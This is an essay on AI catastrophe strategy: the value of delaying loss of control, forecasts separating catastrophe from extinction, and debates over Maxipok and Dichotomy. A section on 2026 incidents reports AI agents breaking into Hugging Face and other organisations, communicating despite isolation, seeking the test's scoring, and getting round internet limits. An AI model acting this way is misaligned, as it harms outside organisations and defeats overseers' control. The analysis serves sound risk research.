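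Most of the tools for slowing a gradual loss of control are social. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places much of the work downstream of AI development, in managing how society adopts the technology and making sure people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues discuss taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight and limits on what AIs may own. They expect such limits to be mostly "stopgaps", because each one gives up some economic value, which creates a reason to evade it. A stopgap can still be worth having if it lasts until something better is ready.

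### Whether people would push back

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these accounts treat people as passive and describe feedback that worsens the decline but hardly any that would slow it. New technology has often met organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke power looms in 1811–12 to the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. Workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds under different laws, so he thinks a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely. The mere expectation of very powerful AI might provoke enough conflict to change how AI develops before such systems arrive, which he calls a "social singularity".

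Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, is hopeful for a similar reason. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thinks gradual progress would make the danger visible. People now have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI could be dangerous, but closer to the threshold they could see it in what existing systems do. He thinks the US and China could then agree not to build superintelligence.

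These arguments are most convincing about the early stages. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The machine-breakers also faced governments that still needed human soldiers, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to let states predict and suppress unrest. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance and governments responding with more of it. Ord's argument also works better for dangerous abilities, which people can see in a demonstration, than for a loss of influence that comes with rising incomes. Jedlička accepts that people could still lose control permanently, and that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before any revolt interrupted it.

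### A race between a solution and a loss of control

Suppose that a solution arrives at a constant yearly rate r, that loss of control arrives at a constant yearly rate h, and that whichever comes first settles the matter. A rate of 0.5 means an average wait of two years. The solution arrives around time t with probability density r × exp(−rt), and the chance that people are still in control by then is exp(−ht). Multiplying the two and adding up over all times gives

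chance that the solution comes first = ∫ r × exp(−rt) × exp(−ht) dt = r / (r + h)

The table shows what happens if safety work halves h. The numbers are illustrative.

| Solution rate (r) | Rate of loss of control (h) | Chance that the solution comes first | Average wait until either happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 → 0.25 | 0% → 0% | 2 → 4 years |
| 0.05 | 0.5 → 0.25 | 9% → 17% | 1.8 → 3.3 years |
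| 0.5 | 0.25 → 0.125 | 67% → 80% | 1.3 → 1.6 years |

If r is zero, the only benefit is the extra years themselves. With about eight billion people alive, two more years come to 16 billion person-years, as much as 200 million lives of 80 years. This assumes that losing control kills everyone. If it would kill about half of all people, as Greenblatt guesses, the gain is about half as large, plus whatever the survivors would have lost in quality of life. And if people would live comfortably under relative disempowerment, an extra year of control adds much less.

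The other two rows show that postponing loss of control can help even if partial success has no value, since in this model people end up with either everything or nothing. Delay still helps in the second row, where a solution takes 20 years on average and loss of control only two, so a hard world isn't necessarily lost.

The threshold model leaves this out because it treats effort as a fixed total. If there is a deadline for solving the problem, delaying it gives people time to put in more effort. In the earlier example with five levels of difficulty, effort was 2 units, and a third unit was worth 30 points. If people do half a unit of work a year, a two-year delay adds that third unit. A six-year delay would add three units and bring even level 5 within reach. So the advice to ignore levels 4 and 5 holds only if nobody can move the deadline very far.

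The odds of success in the race are r/h, so halving h doubles them whatever r is, which adds one bit in Yudkowsky's units. Doubling r raises the chance of success by the same amount, but only lowering h also brings more years. In percentage points, halving h helps most when r is about 0.7 times h, where it adds 17 points. It adds about 8 points when r is a tenth of h, and 1 point when r is a hundredth of h. The gain is again largest at middling difficulty, but there is still some gain in hard worlds.

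### When extra time buys little

The constant rate r is an optimistic assumption for hard worlds, since it allows a breakthrough in the first year. Suppose instead that alignment needs exactly 20 more years of work, the average wait in the second row. People then succeed only if they keep control for all 20 years. Halving h from 0.5 to 0.25 raises their chance of success from about 0.005% to 0.7%, compared with 9% to 17% under the constant r. A short delay therefore helps in a hard world mainly if a sudden insight might solve the problem, because decades of steady work would require a long delay. With Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns, each extra year also adds less than the one before unless the yearly effort grows.

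A slowdown might also delay the solution. If it halves r as well as h, the chance of success stays the same, although people can expect twice as many years before either outcome. This would happen if safety researchers needed advanced models as much as everyone else does, either to study them or to use them as assistants. A delay raises the chance of success only if it slows dangerous capabilities more than it slows safety research.

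Developers could also use the delay to prepare for faster progress later. If they stop training large models but chips and algorithms keep improving, AI may advance in a sudden jump once the pause ends. Suppose r is 0.05, and a pause lowers h from 0.5 to 0.25 for four years, after which h jumps to 1. The chance of success is then 13%, compared with 17% if the reduction lasted and 9% without a pause. Here the jump cancels about half the benefit of a lasting reduction, and a larger jump after a shorter pause could cancel more.

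A solution has to arrive while people can still use it, and that period may end long before they lose the last of their influence. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. He said people couldn't then undo the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AIs, would oppose undoing it. If a decline takes 20 years but becomes irreversible after five, a solution with a 0.05 yearly rate of arrival has a 22% chance of arriving in time, instead of the 63% it would have if all 20 years were usable. Carlsmith's partial loss of control, in which rogue AIs hold only a fraction of civilisation, also leaves time for a solution only as long as people can still act on one.

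Kulveit and colleagues worry that gradual disempowerment would weaken the means societies use to correct their mistakes. If so, r falls and h rises during the decline, so years late in the process are worth much less than years near its start. This is a reason to act early against a gradual loss of control, even though the early signs are the hardest to read.

### What waiting costs

Delay also postpones whatever good aligned AI would do. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) estimates how much people alive today would lose by waiting. About 62 million people die every year, and Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for someone with a fatal heart condition.

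His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means about 1,400 more years. If launching it now would kill everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would fall to 33%. Averaging also ignores people's aversion to risk. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. His later models allow for this caution, which lengthens the best delay.

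The more relevant question is how long to delay a launch for safety research. Each year of waiting lowers the risk, but some people die before they can benefit. A simplified calculation with Bostrom's death rates illustrates this tradeoff for a starting risk of 50%, assuming people value all future years equally.

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Delay that maximises life expectancy | Risk at launch |
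|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | about 9 years | 32% |
| 10% | about 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | about 4 years | 3% |

In his own tables too, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longest when safety progress is fairly slow, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and people gain too little by waiting if progress is very slow. In the extreme case where the risk is very high and hardly falls, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

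These delays are probably too short even on his terms. The model's constant death rate, which gives people 40 more years on average, is 2.5% a year, but the actual rate is about 0.8% (62 million deaths among eight billion people). The actual rate would rise as today's population aged, but in the first years of waiting, roughly a third as many people would die as the model assumes.

The lost benefits also matter less the more likely a launch is to fail. If an AI built now has only a 10% chance of being aligned, waiting a year postpones benefits that had only a 10% chance of arriving. If failure is certain, waiting postpones no benefits, and each year of delay gives people another year to live. Bostrom's argument against long delays is therefore strongest when alignment is easy or moderately difficult. Someone who doesn't know how difficult alignment is has to weigh both possibilities.

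Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who already exist. When a critic in a discussion of the paper feared that others would quote it as a general argument for speed, Bostrom answered that, all things considered, he would not endorse counting only existing people. Anyone who also counts future generations would wait longer for the same reduction in risk, because a catastrophe would prevent those lives too. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls arguments for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances, and criticises both Bostrom's paper and an earlier one by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

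Actors' differing interests might also undo some of the delay that safety work is meant to bring. In Bostrom's model, people who are old or seriously ill do best with an early launch, because they may not live to see a later one. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that actors who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be best for humanity. Sharing safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the overall risk, because a technique that makes a launch somewhat safer might persuade such an actor to launch years earlier, raising h along with r.

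### An extra year or two

In September 2026, Amodei argued for gaining "an extra year or two". The two-rate model gives a rough idea of what that could be worth. Suppose people get one or two years in which they can't lose control but can still find a solution, and then the race continues at the old rates.

| Solution rate (r) | Rate of loss of control (h) | Chance of success without extra time | With one extra year | With two extra years |
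|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 9% | 14% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 80% | 88% |

These gains are large for such a short delay, but they require the delay to suspend the danger. A company that pauses alone lowers h only a little if its rivals carry on.

The value of extra time also depends on when it comes. Bostrom expects safety research to move fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superhuman work but before they deploy it widely, because they can then test the real system and use it to help with the research. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about a year, and much slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to pause for some months or a few years before wide deployment. In some, the best plan also includes speeding up beforehand to reach the productive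 period sooner.

That last piece of advice is risky for anyone worried about gradual disempowerment. Laws and institutions take years to adapt, and speeding up would take away time they need in exchange for a pause that may never happen. Competition will probably be fiercest just when the pause is due. Bostrom admits that nobody fully controls the timing, and lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one. A pause could also move the work into secret or military projects, require oppressive enforcement, or become a permanent ban.

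Some preparations are useful whichever kind of loss is more likely. If people can test how dangerous a system is, they can delay its launch longer when the results are bad and less when they are good. In Bostrom's model, this does better than any launch date fixed in advance, provided that those in charge are willing to act on the results. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring who actually makes decisions in companies and governments, which could similarly show how much time people have left to reverse a gradual loss.

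## What it is worth to make AI catastrophes smaller

Safety work may limit the damage from a failure that it cannot prevent or delay. A failure that would have killed everyone might instead kill a tenth of humanity, or harm only one region.

Grey and Segerie sort AI risks by severity. Individual and local harms affect particular people or places, as when a self-driving car crashes or a city's traffic system fails. The AI Incident Database already lists over 1,000 cases of actual or narrowly avoided harm. A catastrophe affects roughly 10% of the world's population, but people can eventually recover from it, as Europe did after the Black Death killed a third of its inhabitants. Humanity cannot recover from an existential catastrophe.

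But there is no agreed lower limit for a "catastrophe". For Grey and Segerie, mass unemployment could qualify even if it killed no one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. Other forecasters require the deaths of 10% of humanity, about 800 million people. Someone could consistently give a 10% chance to a catastrophe as Saeri and colleagues define it and a 0.1% chance to one that kills 800 million people.

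### The severity curve

A severity curve gives the yearly chance of a disaster that does at least a certain amount of harm. The chance cannot rise as the harm increases, since any disaster that kills at least a million people also kills at least a thousand. The table gives an invented example, with the effects of three possible safety programmes.

| Deaths, at least | No extra work | Every disaster a fifth less likely | Half of extinctions become disasters that kill a tenth of humanity | Half of disasters below a million deaths prevented |
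|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 8% | 10% | 5.5% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 2.4% | 3% | 2% |
| 1 million | 1% | 0.8% | 1% | 1% |
| 800 million | 0.3% | 0.24% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 8 billion (extinction) | 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths a year | 9.6 million | 7.7 million | 6.0 million | 9.6 million |

The bottom row assumes that at most one disaster happens each year and that it kills the fewest people its class allows. Without extra work, a 0.1% chance of extinction contributes 8 million expected deaths a year, and a 0.2% chance of a disaster that kills 800 million contributes 1.6 million. The smaller disasters together contribute about 7,000.

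Lowering only the far end of the curve therefore saves the most lives in this example, although disasters happen as often as before. Preventing half of the disasters below a million deaths makes disasters much rarer but saves only about 100 lives a year on average. So a falling number of AI incidents wouldn't show that the risk of extinction had fallen.

Whether work on the worst disasters or the smaller ones would save more lives depends on how likely the worst ones are. If the two worst classes were a hundred thousand times less likely, they would contribute only about 96 expected deaths a year, and work on the smaller disasters would save more lives.

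### Forecasts that separate catastrophe from extinction

In 2022, 89 experts on various risks and 80 superforecasters took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics. Rose Hadshar reports that participants made separate forecasts for disasters that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years and for extinction, defined as a population below 5,000. The table gives the median answers.

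| Forecast in 2022 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear extinction, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

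The probability that the AI experts gave to extinction is about 6% of the probability they gave to catastrophe for 2030, and 25% for 2100. The superforecasters' ratio rises from 1% to 18% over the same period. Both groups apparently expected catastrophes caused by later AI systems to be more likely to kill everyone. These ratios are rough because each probability is the median answer to a separate question.

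The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Which risk is the greater worry therefore depends on whether someone wants to prevent any catastrophe or cares mainly about extinction.

Forecasters who doubted that AI would cause extinction pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others replied that an AI might need to succeed only once, or might make Earth uninhabitable while pursuing something else. If the doubters are right, a catastrophe could fall far short of extinction, and helping remote communities survive without outside support might make extinction even less likely. Such help would do little against the dangers the others described.

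Forecasters who gave AI catastrophe a low probability still saw value in extra work to reduce the risk. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an additional $10,000 for reducing existential risk. Asked in the final survey how to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing efforts, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk. Hadshar suggests they may have thought AI was underfunded at the margin but deserved less money overall.

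Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. Forecasting ended a month before ChatGPT was released, so the forecasts are best read as a record of what participants thought at the time.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer figures from a survey in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70%, and members of the public 35%. For a disaster that kills more than 10% of humanity, the survey covered two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

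| Median expert's chance that AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

On these figures, an event that passes the lower limit by 2050 is 12 to 62 times as likely as one that kills a tenth of humanity. The estimates for rapid progress are similar to the AI experts' estimates from 2022, but those earlier forecasts weren't conditional on rapid progress, so the similarity doesn't show that opinion has stayed the same. The new results don't include a figure for extinction.

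Saeri and colleagues asked experts how much safety measures would reduce the risks from AI. With no new measures aimed at AI, the experts put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years at 21.5% on average. With "pragmatic" measures, meaning cost-effective efforts by companies and governments, their estimate fell to 12%. The estimate for misalignment fell by 8 points to 9%. None of the 24 risks in the study fell below 5%.

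These answers describe a lower curve at only one point, a million deaths or the equivalent. The scale has no higher class, so we can't tell from them whether the measures would make extinction less likely or only prevent milder catastrophes. The experts may also have imagined quite different measures, because the description was deliberately brief.

The two 2026 studies are hard to reconcile. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts gave a one-in-four chance that an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, if it ever happened, would happen by 2031. Combined with the 62%, this implies a chance of about 16%. Saeri and colleagues report a higher chance, 21.5%, even though their figure covers only one source of risk and a much higher number of deaths. This may be partly because a few very high answers can raise an average but not a median. Saeri and colleagues also count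 damage to democracy or privacy, which is harder to measure. Either way, even the next five years of the curve are very uncertain.

### What people keep after a smaller disaster

The most obvious gain is in lives. If an AI catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity instead of everyone, about 7.2 billion more people survive, not counting anyone born later.

The survivors may also still have working institutions, such as courts, hospitals and elected governments. Two disasters with the same number of deaths can differ greatly in how well these institutions survive. Saeri and colleagues class authoritarian lock-in with a million deaths, but acknowledge it might belong closer to 100 million. If so, work that protects institutions could be worth far more than a count of deaths suggests.

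Recovery depends on whether people can regain control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) bases its three bands on persistence as well as severity. An AI that kills nobody but holds power permanently could be worse for humanity's future than one that kills thousands before people shut it down.

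Historical recoveries are an imperfect guide to recovery from an AI catastrophe. Grey and Segerie cite work arguing that a permanent collapse of civilisation is possible but extremely unlikely. But the people who rebuilt after the Black Death didn't face an opponent that could plan against them. If a misaligned AI is still running after a disaster, the survivors have to contain it before they can rebuild. Emergency plans, which Stix and colleagues recommend preparing in advance, could help at that stage even if they did nothing to prevent the disaster.

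People who survive a disaster can also learn from it. Grey and Segerie point out that nobody can do this after an existential catastrophe, so people have to prevent one without that kind of evidence. Smaller disasters would provide some, which is one objection to preventing them.

### Whether small disasters are useful warnings

People might take the risk of extinction seriously only after a smaller disaster. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any AI disaster could kill 10% of humanity. If they are right, safety work that prevents smaller disasters could make the largest ones more likely.

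The invented example shows how much this could matter. Preventing half of the disasters below a million deaths saves about 100 lives a year, but it also lowers the yearly chance of a warning by 4.5 percentage points. Suppose that each warning would have cut the next year's expected deaths by a fraction f. Losing those warnings then costs

4.5% × f × 9.6 million lives, or about 430,000 × f

This is more than 100 lives if f is above about 0.024%, so a tiny improvement in people's behaviour after a disaster would be enough to make preventing it harmful on balance. But if disasters make people behave slightly worse, preventing them saves far more than 100 lives. The value of preventing a small disaster therefore depends mainly on whether that disaster would make later ones less or more likely.

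*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to expect no improvement. It models a race to build artificial general intelligence, in which a limited disaster has little effect unless it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose. The disaster can make them race faster, depending on how they believe they compare with their rivals. It slows them down only if it is severe enough to lead to new rules, such as making developers pay for the harm they do to others or requiring the winner to share extraordinary profits. The paper also cites work by Growiec and Prettner on a different mechanism, in which people who see a larger threat to their future become more impatient and have less incentive to reduce it.

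Some warnings might also be misleading. A small disaster caused by a simple mistake could lead to rules that prevent that mistake but don't reduce the danger of misaligned AI. Stix and colleagues worry that without a clear definition of loss of control, people will raise false alarms over minor events and miss the real early signs. Repeated false alarms could make the public less willing to believe a real warning.

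It may be possible to get the warnings without the disasters. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks whether researchers could set up controlled demonstrations that convince decision-makers, and also lists failed attempts by AI systems to do something misaligned as possible warnings. It leaves open what turns a warning into useful change, and suggests studying how people responded to similar events in the past. Waiting for clearer evidence is also risky. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may choose ineffective or even harmful policies if they act early, but may leave society vulnerable if they wait.

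The objection is also weaker if work on small failures helps with large ones. If f is 10%, the lost warnings lead to about 43,000 deaths a year in the example. Work that also made every larger disaster half a percent less likely would prevent about 48,000. The objection therefore applies mainly to patches that prevent visible accidents and do nothing about the causes of worse ones.

### What followed the incidents of 2026

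In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, published a *Brief independent investigation* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

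At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. These incidents look like deviations, the mildest of the three bands on Stix and colleagues' scale, and none was a catastrophe.

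The companies reacted within weeks. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier forms of training for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got round limits on its internet access during training. The company then paused all other work in which its most capable models used tools, the Press Trust of India reported.

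OpenAI might have paused work in August even without the break-in, because of the risk from its unreleased Astra model. Reuters reported that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and that it paused some internal work on the model.

The government response is even harder to attribute to the incidents. Senator Josh Hawley did open an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. But according to Axios, the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition agency, had started investigating several AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. The strongest government action came even earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June. The agents attacked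 Hugging Face a month later, so a public disaster isn't always necessary for a government to act.

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already called for pacing the development of the most advanced models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, though Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

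So far, this fits the prediction in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* fairly well. The companies paused for a time, but the accord didn't make them liable for the harm they cause, and OpenAI later released another Astra model. But a few months is too short to judge, since investigations and laws take longer. Before these incidents, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

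We can learn little from the incidents about how people would respond to a disaster that killed thousands, or how likely one is. Governments that accept a voluntary agreement after break-ins might pass strict laws after mass deaths, or might blame a rival country and speed up AI development. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* finds some support for strategic deception and reward hacking in present models, but warns that the evidence is weak overall because testing is immature, and that this doesn't mean the risk is low.

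Some evidence suggests that warnings needn't involve large losses. The August pauses followed incidents that were far from catastrophic, and much of what outsiders learned about the Hugging Face attack came from the investigations afterwards. If better safeguards had stopped the agents before they got in, METR could still have studied their messages and published its findings, provided OpenAI had disclosed the attempt. Developers who make incidents rarer or less harmful can therefore preserve much of the warning by reporting failed attempts.

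## Whether partial gains matter beside the value of the long-term future

Surviving an AI takeover, keeping control for a few more years, or losing a tenth of humanity instead of all of it would matter enormously to the people alive at the time. But those people may be a tiny fraction of everyone who could ever live. If most of what is at stake lies in the distant future, and a partly aligned AI would lose nearly all of it, then partial gains are too small to matter, and safety work is worth doing only for its chance of full success. On this view, the threshold model is right for moral reasons, even if alignment comes in degrees.

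Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) estimates how large that future could be. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 people could still live lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. If people also settled other star systems and ran minds on computers, the figure could be 10^52 lives or more. Bostrom cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because only extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. Most people see the larger difference between peace and the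 99% war.

These estimates assume that humanity could last a very long time. If the chance of extinction were a constant 0.1% each year, humanity would survive for about 1,000 years on average, and preventing one catastrophe today would save far fewer lives. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that the yearly risk might be much lower, and that it is reasonable to assign a 5 or 10% chance that something such as space settlement will permanently secure humanity's survival. Even a 5% chance of 10^16 lives gives an expected number of lives over 60,000 times today's population.

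### The Maxipok rule

Bostrom concludes that people who want to help humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls this rule Maxipok. An OK outcome requires more than survival, since he also counts "flawed realisation" as an existential catastrophe, meaning a future in which humanity reaches the highest feasible level of technology but irreversibly achieves only a small part of the value it could have had. If a partly aligned AI left people comfortable on Earth but spent all other resources on something worthless, that would count as an existential catastrophe under Maxipok, just as extinction would.

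Bostrom describes the rule as, at best, a rule of thumb. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, points out that the size of the future also makes other lasting changes important. He calls these "trajectory changes" and gives the example of the US Constitution, which could easily have been different and is now hard to change. Preventing extinction is worth more than making the whole future a millionth better, but on Bostrom's lowest estimate that improvement is still worth ten billion lives, and it might be much easier to achieve.

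In an e-mail that Beckstead published with the essay, Bostrom replied that getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state already counts as an existential catastrophe. He wrote that the concept of existential catastrophe is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad. It is less useful if many roughly equally likely futures vary continuously in how good they are, because people would then need a more complicated calculation. But he considered extinction fairly all-or-nothing and mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time.

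So Maxipok is a poor guide to partial alignment if the outcome curve is gentle. It also requires a sharp boundary between existential catastrophes and other outcomes. No such boundary exists, since people don't fully agree on what counts as an existential catastrophe, as Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Suppose a future can be worth 0, 0.2 or 1. Project A moves 5 percentage points of probability from 0 to 0.2, a gain in expected value of 0.01. Project B moves 2 percentage points from 0.2 to 1, a gain of 0.016. If a future worth 0.2 is OK, Maxipok favours A, which does less good. If it is a catastrophe, Maxipok favours B and assigns A no value.

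### Two ways to improve the future

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue against Maxipok by dividing an action's impact into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript x stands for the action, and b for a baseline in which someone wastes the time or money instead. The action's total impact is

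(Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

The first term, "existential impact", is the gain from making a catastrophe less likely. The second term, "trajectory impact", is the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe happens.

In their example, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, which would lower the value of the future by 5%. If the baseline future is worth 1, the existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05. The world government would make the future 4% worse overall, yet someone following Maxipok would choose it.

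Cotton-Barratt objects to calling Maxipok false because of such cases. He argues that a rule of thumb can give good advice without always being right, so the fair test is how often it helps compared with alternative rules. MacAskill and Assadi state a more exact version, on which any action that is close to the best overall in the highest-stakes decisions must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. Cotton-Barratt thinks this is much stronger than what he accepted when he generally agreed with Maxipok. Before giving up the rule, he would want proof that better actions exist and practical guidance for finding them.

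His objection is fair to Bostrom, who never claimed that the rule always holds. But the case for ignoring partial gains depends on that stronger claim, because someone who uses Maxipok as a rule of thumb can still make an exception for a project that would make a takeover much less bad.

### The claim that futures come in two kinds

Trajectory impact would hardly matter if all futures without a catastrophe were about equally good. This is part of what MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, the claim that, whatever people do, nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or of one very high value. More exactly, the claim is that the difference intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe has a probability distribution with two narrow peaks and very little between them. If people can change how likely each peak is, and differences within a peak are tiny compared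 with the distance between the peaks, an action can do a lot of good only by moving probability from the low peak to the high one.

Dichotomy doesn't imply that partial alignment is worthless, because a slightly misaligned AI might still lead to a future in the high peak. The threshold model also assumes that any shortfall in alignment leads to the low peak.

Dichotomy seems implausible at face value, because a world dictator who could not be removed could make the future about as good or as bad as he liked. But MacAskill and Assadi take three arguments for it seriously, and each has different implications for a partly aligned AI.

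### Whether good civilisations become nearly perfect

One argument develops Bostrom's remark that good civilisations might approach the best path. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity. An object passing a planet either escapes or falls towards it, and similarly, any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90%. If this were true, a good deal of misalignment might do little harm in the long run, as long as the AI left people, or its own values, free to improve.

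They doubt that improvement would be so reliable. A dictator who lives forever might learn what is good and not care, or refuse to hear any argument that could change his mind. A misaligned AI that protects its goals from correction would be in much the same position.

Very rich civilisations might also converge if, as Barnett's critic argued, people would spend most of their resources on moral aims once their selfish wants were satisfied. MacAskill and Assadi answer that some selfish desires may never be satisfied, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. If many people each want to be the richest, their competition could also absorb unlimited resources. And people with moral aims could be mistaken about what is good and, for example, build endless temples to a god.

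A reader of their work offered a partial defence. People who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, have a reason to share evidence, and their views might converge as they do. But if one person simply wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, no evidence will settle their disagreement. People might also converge on a mistake, and then most futures would be similar but not very good.

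### If there is a limit to how good things can get

The value of the future may have an upper limit, so that doubling a large and happy population makes things much less than twice as good. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are very happy, free and at peace, on an Earth that is once again a natural paradise. Intuitively, they think, people guaranteed this future should not trade it for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of an even better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, however good the better future is. If this intuition is right, many futures in which humanity survives might be close to the best possible.

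This supports Dichotomy only if the limit lies in a fairly narrow range, low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it but high enough that the world isn't close to it already. A limit on total value also makes today's choices depend on how well ancient or alien civilisations fared, which seems absurd. And if the universe already contains a great deal of value elsewhere, humanity can change the total only slightly. A curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, so people should then act almost as if value had no limit.

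The limit may also apply only to good things. If a civilisation full of suffering grows ten times larger, it seems roughly ten times worse. Bad futures could then lie anywhere between neutral and extremely terrible, rather than clustering around one value. Humanity could in principle reach about 10^22 star systems, and if one good solar system is already near the limit, the worst possible future could be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best one is good. Even a tiny chance of the worst future would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation, which is the opposite of what Maxipok assumes. One reader thought large numbers of people would be unlikely to have such terrible lives if they could end them, unless someone created suffering to carry out a threat.

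If there is a low limit on how much value the future can hold, partial gains matter more. An AI that took the rest of the galaxy but left people one thriving solar system would preserve almost all the possible value. So the same low limit that makes most futures in which people survive equally good also removes the reason for ignoring what people might keep after a takeover.

### If the best uses of resources are far better than others

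MacAskill and Assadi use the name "valorium" for whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources. "Extremity of the best" is their name for the claim that valorium is over a thousand times as good, per unit of resources, as the average of the other good things a civilisation is likely to produce. If this is true, Dichotomy could hold because a civilisation either makes valorium and is enormously good, or makes something else and is nearly worthless by comparison.

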